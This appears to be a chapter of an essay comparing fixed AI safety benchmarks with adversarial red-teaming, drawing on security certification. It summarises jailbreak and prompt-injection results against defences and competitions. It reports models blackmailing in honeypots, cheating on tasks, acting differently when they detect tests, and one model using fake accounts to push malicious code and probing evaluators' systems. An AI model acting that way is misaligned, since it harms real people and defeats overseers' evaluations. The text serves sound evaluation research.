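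More teams would help. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared several formulas on real inspections of requirements documents. They found that all of the formulas were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, usually because their defect totals were too low. But at Kelsey's 2006 prices, having four independent teams test one voting system would cost roughly $400,000 or more.

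## Fixed tests and adversarial search on AI models

Researchers have used both fixed tests and adversarial search on many of the same AI models and defences, sometimes in a single study. This allows a more direct comparison than the voting machines did, because California's attackers and the private laboratories worked separately. Search usually finds many more failures, but it is less reliable for showing which of two models is safer, because the results depend heavily on who searches, how long they search and who judges the answers.

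Most of these studies use one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Injections matter most for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or changing files.

### How a fixed safety benchmark runs

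HarmBench, a typical safety benchmark, has 400 harmful requests. The evaluator sends each one to the model, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer is harmful. The score is the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

*INFUSE* (2026) describes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that scores each run with two judges, a language model and a rule-based check. On average, the language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks had compromised the agent, compared with 15.4% for the rule-based check. No model refused more than 1% of the time. The benchmark also measures how well agents complete the user's task with and without an attack, which is useful because a defence could stop every attack by leaving the agent unable to do the task.

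Fixed prompts are good for comparing versions of a model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI chose the requests, so the results are better evidence of a change between versions than of what a new attacker would find.

Benchmarks also work well for common harms, which a few hundred prompts can detect. But a fixed test may not give the same score twice, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, suggest repeating the runs to get an approximate rate. They also warn that the prompts have to suit the product. A banking chatbot's score on requests unrelated to banking could be very misleading.

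### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with fixed lists of known attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence. Their automated methods repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attacks to write the next batch. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

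AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, includes a fixed set of injection attacks. These succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against a third defence, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive search. The table gives the adaptive results for all twelve defences.

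| Kind of defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3 defences) | Remind the model which text to trust or what the user asked for | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teach the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% success |
| Filters (4) | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% success against one, over 90% against the others |
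| Hidden checks (2) | Run a secret test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% success against one, or 95% with knowledge of the defence; the other followed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The filters failed partly because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. One of the hidden checks, MELON, relied on the attacker not knowing how it worked, much as the favourable review of Sequoia's voting machines relied on the operating system being private. In both cases, attackers succeeded without knowing the hidden details.

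On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since hundreds of people had a chance to find each attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much of it an attacker would need. Their results therefore refute the claim that these defences are robust, but a defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop a casual one. The researchers consider filters useful against casual attackers.

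### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs AI red-teaming contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

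The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario. With ten attacks per scenario, most models, including some that had not been in the competition, broke the rules in nearly all of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, even though in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of this.

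Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, but the size of the difference depends on the measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Saved attacks that succeeded when the organisers reran them | 2.5% | 45% |

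Although the rate was only 0.5%, participants beat the model in about a third of the scenarios. The ranking of models can also change. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but two others did worse on the saved attacks.

The saved attacks also show how much a fixed test depends on where its items came from. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked against Opus, so a benchmark made only from those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score.

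Successes in this competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, whereas discoveries slowed over time in the software bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied. The organisers removed only identical attacks, so participants could reword a working attack and score again. The number of successes therefore doesn't measure how quickly they found new weaknesses. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

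Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. They could also insert their text only once in each conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for this kind of one-step attack, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five rounds in 2026 up to August. Reflection is also helping to fund a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agent software in actual use, which should be a more realistic test than a simulated workplace.

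### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Participants beat every model, so it is more useful to ask how hard that was. AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

The time needed varies enormously, as these figures show:

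| System | Type of harmful request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier of two systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| The later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A model in an undated talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The undated figures come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. They suggest that developers have concentrated on a few dangerous subjects and left others poorly defended. AISI found the same pattern, as well as large differences between companies. The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result in May 2026. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI's test, but AISI couldn't verify how well the updated safeguards worked.

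An increase in attack time from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but under Common Criteria's general scoring table neither attack earns points for time, because both took less than a day. The later attack would still score higher overall, because an expert had to invent something new, whereas the earlier one used a publicly known weakness.

The hours also depend on how much access and help the experts get. For one set of biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models without some of their protections, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that testers could examine others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers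 can automate most of the search, hours of expert work will become a poor measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find.

Some developers also offer bounties for jailbreaks. AISI treats the bounties as a safeguard as well as a test, because they help a company find and block attacks that are spreading online.

### Growing new tests out of old ones

Fixed prompts can also be the starting point for a search. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research that does this with three AI models. A Challenger writes the tests, a Target takes them, and a Judge assesses the result. Each round goes like this:

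1. CART chooses a type of risk and a style of test, based on the results so far.
2. It may take a case from an existing benchmark as a starting point.
3. The Challenger writes a new test, varying details such as the setting, language or role.
4. The Target answers. If it is an agent, it uses imitation tools that record its actions but can't affect anything real.
5. The Judge decides whether the Target failed and how serious the failure was, and CART saves the result for later rounds.

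CART first tries every type of risk once, then divides a limited budget between known weaknesses and risks it has hardly tested. For a risk with *f* failures in *n* tests, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), and it usually tests the risk with the highest draw. The average draw is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.57 for three failures in five tests and 0.05 for no failures in twenty. Draws vary widely for a risk with only one or two tests, so CART still tests it sometimes.

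Zhang and colleagues compared CART with sending the original benchmark prompts to seven models. They allowed CART 1,000 rounds on each of two collections of text prompts and 3,200 on a collection for agents. Every model with a result on the original prompts had a higher overall failure rate under CART. The difference was largest for agents, where the original prompts exposed almost no failures.

This doesn't show how much CART gained by learning from earlier results. The Challenger also rewrote the prompts, and a rewritten prompt might work better even without any memory of earlier results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these effects, and suggest a comparison with randomly expanded tests on the same budget. "Failure" here includes false statements and unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help.

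A second experiment used one Target, Kimi K2.6, and tried all 49 combinations of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Source of the tests | Judge: Claude | Judge: GPT | Judge: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Challenger: Gemini | 8.1% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Challenger: Claude | 20.3% | 24.3% | 9.7% |
| Challenger: GPT | 27.7% | 51.0% | 77.0% |

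Across all seven Judges, the original prompts gave rates from 0% to 5.5%. The adaptive runs, all against the same model, gave rates from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation. This resembles the differences between human penetration testers, but here the differences have been measured.

The Judges' results didn't converge with more testing. With GPT as Challenger, each Judge's failure rate had almost stopped changing by 285 tests, but the rates ranged from 27.7% to 77%. Someone who had seen only one of these runs could easily have assumed its rate was accurate because it was stable.

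It isn't clear why the Judges differed so much. Their verdicts steer the search, so different Judges may have led it to different weaknesses, and some may also have been stricter than others. Six models reviewed 282 verdicts from another run and agreed with 98.9% of them, but Kimi had played all three roles in that run. Having all seven Judges score the same answers from the GPT runs would be a better check.

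### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A valid comparison requires two rates that accurately measure the same thing.

One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method took 392 answers to each harmful request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the older method took one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The new method could therefore have scored higher because it had more tries.

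Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2. They sampled 50 answers to each request, with the model set to give very varied responses, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60% for most of them. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least have to outperform sampling 50 answers to the plain request.

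The same problem affects part of the contrast in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An adaptive attacker gets many tries at each goal, so the increase from 1% to over 95% reflects both better attacks and more attempts, and doesn't show how much each individual attack improved. The higher figure is still relevant to security because real attackers can also try repeatedly.

The competitions have a similar difficulty. The 2025 contest recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but the organisers reported an average success rate of 12.7%. They counted user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but one competition's rate per session isn't comparable with another's rate per attempt.

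Judges can also create a difference where none exists. If *a* is the true rate of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × *a* + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the second and third rows below follow from their other figures.

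| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. In practice, other researchers found that two automated judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to guard against this sort of error.

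A fixed test can have these problems too, and its prompts may be wrong from the start. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the group on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one of ten cases. A model that helpfully answers such requests gets a worse safety score.

Chouldechova and colleagues object to computing a rate from a collection of attacks and then ranking models by it, but not to using a single attack to show that a model can fail.

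### What each approach found that the other missed

Adversarial search showed that defences with excellent scores on known attacks had almost no resistance to new ones. It also uncovered attack templates that worked in many situations and on models from several companies, which a list of separate prompts would be unlikely to reveal. In tests of agents, Zhang and colleagues found many failures that appeared only after the Challenger changed the context of a request the agent had originally handled safely.

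Fixed tests found some weaknesses that adversarial search missed. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed results, all seven models have scores from both methods on three abilities. In 8 of those 21 comparisons, the original prompts revealed more risk than CART. In the tests of proper tool use, CART recorded no risk for four models, while the original prompts found a little in each of the four.

The likely reason is that an adaptive search runs more tests where it has already found failures. In one run of 99 rounds, two-thirds of CART's tests after the first pass covered only two of the twelve types of risk. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but it can leave other areas with very few tests. A benchmark tests every item, including the ones that look unpromising. The gaps it found were mostly small, though, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many tests each score came from, so some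 of them may be due to chance.

A broad list also makes it easy to find harmful requests that a model answers without any trick. AISI found some even in subjects where the developer had installed safeguards. A red teamer working on a difficult jailbreak has little reason to go through the easy requests one by one.

Both approaches can miss failures outside the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises AI red teams for concentrating on individual models and neglecting the people, software and organisations around them. Agent competitions partly correct this by including tools and documents. But they still test one agent at a time, so they would miss a problem that spreads between systems, like the virus that researchers built for Ohio's voting machines.

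## Where AI systems differ from certified security products

The security record can guide AI evaluation only where an AI model resembles a router, a smart card or a voting machine in ways that matter for testing. Some of the differences between AI models and these products weaken fixed tests, some weaken adversarial search, and a few are smaller than they seem.

### No agreed meaning of "safe"

A firewall's security target lists what the firewall must do, and an evaluator can check each item. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that no standard assessment exists for the "general" safety of an AI model, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. The paper draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle.

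Safety engineers also state how much failure they will accept. Safety integrity levels, a scale that Khlaaf and West describe, limit how often a protection may fail when someone needs it. Level 1 allows failure on 1% to 10% of occasions, and level 4, the strictest, on 0.001% to 0.01%. AI companies instead claim in their safety frameworks, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a figure for the acceptable risk.

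A failure-rate threshold would give a benchmark a meaningful pass mark. Zero failures on 520 prompts, which supports a failure rate below 0.57%, would be enough for level 2 (0.1% to 1%) but not for level 3, and only if the prompts resembled the product's real use. Without a threshold, the result shows little more than that the model passed the benchmark.

Adversarial search needs less specification, but attackers still have to know what counts as success. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one model's failure rate depended heavily on the judge, and vague definitions of failure may be part of the reason.

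Khlaaf and West write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, where context matters most. But some requirements apply almost everywhere, since hardly any customer needs a model that teaches novices to make biological weapons. Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour, and an evaluator can check a model against these much as a laboratory checks a router against the vendor's claims. The comparison with certification therefore works for a specific prohibition or a single-purpose product, such as a banking chatbot, but it doesn't support certifying a general-purpose model as "safe".

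### The same input can give different results

In July 2026 the UK AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

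This flaw appears in about 21% of runs, though 43 runs are only enough to place the rate between 11% and 35%. At 21%, an evaluator who ran the test once would have a 79% chance of missing the flaw, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Certified products are usually more predictable than AI systems. The IBM 4758 revealed its keys whenever someone sent the right commands. Some flaws in ordinary software appear only occasionally, for example when two events happen in an unlucky order, but an engineer can usually trace them to particular lines of code.

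Khlaaf and West cite randomness as one reason AI systems pose an "intractable" number of risks. For randomness alone, that seems too pessimistic, because evaluators can repeat a test and estimate how often the model fails. Randomness is mainly a problem for fixed tests that run each item once, since a model can pass by luck. In an adversarial search, one successful attack still proves that the model can fail.

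How much it matters that a flaw rarely works depends on who is trying to exploit it. For a persistent attacker whom nobody blocks, a flaw that works 1% of the time is almost as useful as one that works every time. Common Criteria already accounts for repeated attempts in its worked example of the terminal with a short PIN, where it rates the protection by how many tries an attacker needs.

### Training on a flaw may not remove it

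When MIT's programmers repaired the pointer flaw in Multics, anyone with the source code could read the new check and see which pointers it refused. AI developers often repair a model by training it further. This changes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, but nobody can read those numbers to find out which requests the model will now refuse.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how well such repairs work. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers tested for this with three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or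 parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Bad behaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that resist the temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

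Training on cases like the honeypots did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. The larger set of similar dilemmas seems to have fixed the problem only if we judge by these figures alone. The model trained to give advice did best in an older version of those audits, although its training resembled the honeypots much less.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

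Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. It mostly undermines fixed tests, because their scores improve while the underlying problem remains. An adversarial search can move on to cases unlike the training examples. But if developers then train only on what the search found, similar attacks may still work.

The same repair can also affect two models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values each was meant to have, then gave them identical further training. Two models could still adopt different values, depending on those documents. A repair that worked on one version of a model may therefore need checking again on the next.

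The evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* comes from one company's older models, and its audits could have missed problems. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak. Some protections, such as limits on which files an agent can open, lie outside the model, and engineers can patch those like any other software.

Software patches can be narrow too, as MIT's was. Weissman's advice to repeat the whole penetration test after repairs applies more strongly to a retrained model than to patched software, because nobody can inspect the model's repair.

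### The model may recognise the test

California's red team wrote voting-machine firmware that counted correctly during the accuracy test but changed votes in the election. A voting machine does this only if somebody programs it to, whereas an AI model can detect signs that it is being tested, and may behave differently because of them, without anyone having planned it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release test in which 96% of runs had Claude Mythos 5.2 considering whether it was under evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

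Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its assessment of the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of awareness of being tested as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

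A model can consider whether it is in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure the link between awareness and behaviour by examining activity inside the model. According to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

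A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, in an environment where it could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line labelling the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the label would have understated its cheating by a factor of nearly five. However, the experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment with a blatant label, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

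Awareness can also make behaviour worse. After the incident at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. That reasoning isn't a complete excuse, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

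Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret for an AI system than for a certified security product. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Improved training could explain the difference, or the models could have detected that they were being evaluated.

Fixed tests are probably affected most, because their items are often public and look alike. A long series of strange requests from a red team is also easy to recognise, which could limit what the team learns, as Kaur suspects. But real attackers send strange requests too, and a model that becomes cautious whenever it sees one may be equally cautious with attackers. The results of a search for jailbreaks should therefore be more reliable than those of a test of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

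Evaluators can measure part of the effect by running the same case with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. The model's written reasoning may become less useful for detecting whether it recognises a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A failure during a test is still evidence of a problem, but a clean result is even less informative than in security testing, because it may show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

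### Capability tests examine the attacker's tools

Testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon measures a dangerous ability, rather than whether a protection holds. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet on the institute's work, accordingly lists safeguards separately from abilities in cyber security, biology and chemistry.

Khlaaf and West argue that capability test results are not safety hazards in the engineering sense, because they don't describe how a particular system fails in a particular use. But they accept that capability tests can be constructive when evaluators combine them with systematic safety analysis.

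A single success proves that a model has an ability, but even many failures may only mean that nobody prompted it in the right way. An incompetent tester therefore gets reassuring results, as in a penetration test.

A model might also score below its real ability on a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists another limitation of its analysis, which is that the model might have stronger "covert capabilities" than the company believes. A test can overstate a model's ability too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, but the score alone would have shown only that it failed the task.

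Fixed tests are useful here because a list of increasingly difficult tasks shows roughly how far a model can get. Adversarial search is less useful when there is no barrier to get past, though the evaluator still needs to try many ways of getting the model to perform well.

Capability tests do have a place in the certification framework, because they can inform ratings of attack potential. In the Common Criteria example, the invented attack on a router scored 11 points, 6 of them for requiring an expert. If an AI model lets a layman do the expert's part, the score falls to 5 and the router fails at every level, even though the router hasn't changed. A certifier can therefore learn from a capability test how strong ordinary attackers have become, but not whether any product resists them.

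### Models change faster than certificates

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*). Version 5.1 came next, followed by version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A Common Criteria evaluation takes six months to a year, so one that began in June would have been unfinished when version 5.2 arrived.

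The software around a model matters as much as the version number. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Testing Mythos therefore provides little evidence of whether an ordinary user of Fable could get dangerous help.

Those safeguards change too. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both could be true if most of the requests it no longer blocks are harmless. The number of blocked requests doesn't show whether the safeguards are still as strong, so testers have to attack the new version to find out.

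Frequent changes to an AI system make adversarial search harder to keep up to date than fixed tests. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark with little effort. Experts who spent weeks attacking the old version can start from their old attacks, but they have to redo much of the work.

Patel describes similar difficulties with cloud services and continuously updated software. The narrow wording of a Common Criteria certificate suits AI models well, because it ties the result to one version in one configuration. For a model, the configuration has to include the safeguards active during the test.

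### The dispute over "red teaming"

Some critics think the comparison with security testing was always doubtful, because AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" without much of its original meaning. Khlaaf and West point out that a red-team exercise in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a realistic staged attack. They would call most AI red teaming boundary testing or stress testing, which looks for failures on unusual inputs, and they object that it doesn't specify the context in which a harm would occur.

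They find that much of what is missing is a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what the attacker wants and can do. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a successful prompt would help anyone cause harm.

CSET similarly criticizes the narrowed meaning of "red teaming" but welcomes the term's popularity, because public events such as the one at DEF CON teach people why AI needs testing. It also notes that some companies use the term more broadly. Google's account of its red teaming, for example, includes attempts to steal a model and to plant a trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

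Majumdar and colleagues draw on history to argue for a wider use of red teaming. They trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In their account, it developed into a way of challenging plans and assumptions, then narrowed to an adversarial exercise in cybersecurity before AI developers took it up. They want red teams to include policy experts and ethicists, and to ask before a project begins whether it needs AI at all.

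This is a good answer to the claim that the word belongs to computer security, but it doesn't answer the objection about threat models, which concerns what a test can prove. Majumdar and colleagues themselves criticize red teams that only look for flaws in models.

The objection applies to some AI tests much more than to others. In the 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, the organisers specified where an attacker could insert text and which harmful action the agent had to take. This is a threat model, although a generous one for the attacker, so the lessons of penetration testing apply fairly directly. They hardly apply to getting a chatbot to give a wrong answer to a maths problem, which has no obvious attacker and is closer to ordinary quality testing.

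## Combining fixed protocols with adversarial search in AI evaluation

An evaluator who wants the benefits of both a fixed test and an open-ended search has to decide in advance what each must show and what happens when one of them finds a problem. A combined scheme could have six parts:

- a fixed test, with the harms, thresholds, sample sizes and decision rule registered in advance;
- a search for vulnerabilities, with stated access, effort and rules of engagement, and a positive control;
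- a rule for what a finding does;
- a way to turn findings into later tests while keeping some test cases secret;
- a list of events that reopen the evaluation;
- an arrangement for choosing and paying the testers.

Most of these ideas already appear in official rules or published proposals, though rarely all together.

### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for both kinds of test. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

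The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available on the Future of Life Institute's website, covers only the most advanced models and was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. These companies must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour. They must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, using testers who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about.

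The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but its evaluation requirements don't include a sample size, a number of testers or a positive control. Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. They can do without them if they search early and find nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

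Official guidance elsewhere deals mainly with fixed tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide that covers only automated benchmarks, with guides to other kinds of evaluation to follow. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published a guide to automated evaluations in July that excludes red-team testing. ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, reports that NIST also released a draft method in August for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

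A fixed procedure is easier to write down than a search, so it makes sense for these bodies to start there. But an organisation that follows the available instructions could easily end up doing its search with much less care than its benchmark.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in January 2026. Independent auditors would check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and would see information that those companies keep confidential. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with these rough estimates of cost and readiness:

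| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and some confidential information about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' inner workings, internal safety documents and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
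| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments that had not yet begun. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

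Like the levels in Common Criteria, these levels describe how thorough the examination is, not how safe the product is, so an auditor could in principle be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The meaning of a clean result also depends on the level. At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they may miss any that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, and they mostly rely on what the company tells them for the rest. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

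The main difference from Common Criteria is that these auditors would consider the whole company, whereas a Common Criteria vendor draws the evaluation boundary around one version of one product. Brundage and colleagues fear that an audit could be right about a model but wrong about the company's risk, perhaps because the company uses a more dangerous model internally or somebody relaxes a filter after the audit. Banks made much the same mistake when they relied on the IBM 4758's certificate.

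Under the proposal, all audits would follow the same steps so that another auditor could check the work, but auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the scope when something looked wrong. Adversarial testing would be central to audits of security and misuse, based on the lesson from penetration testing that "creativity and realism matter more than static checklists". The proposal also includes a caution from penetration testing that a hostile state might break in even if testers imitating it fail.

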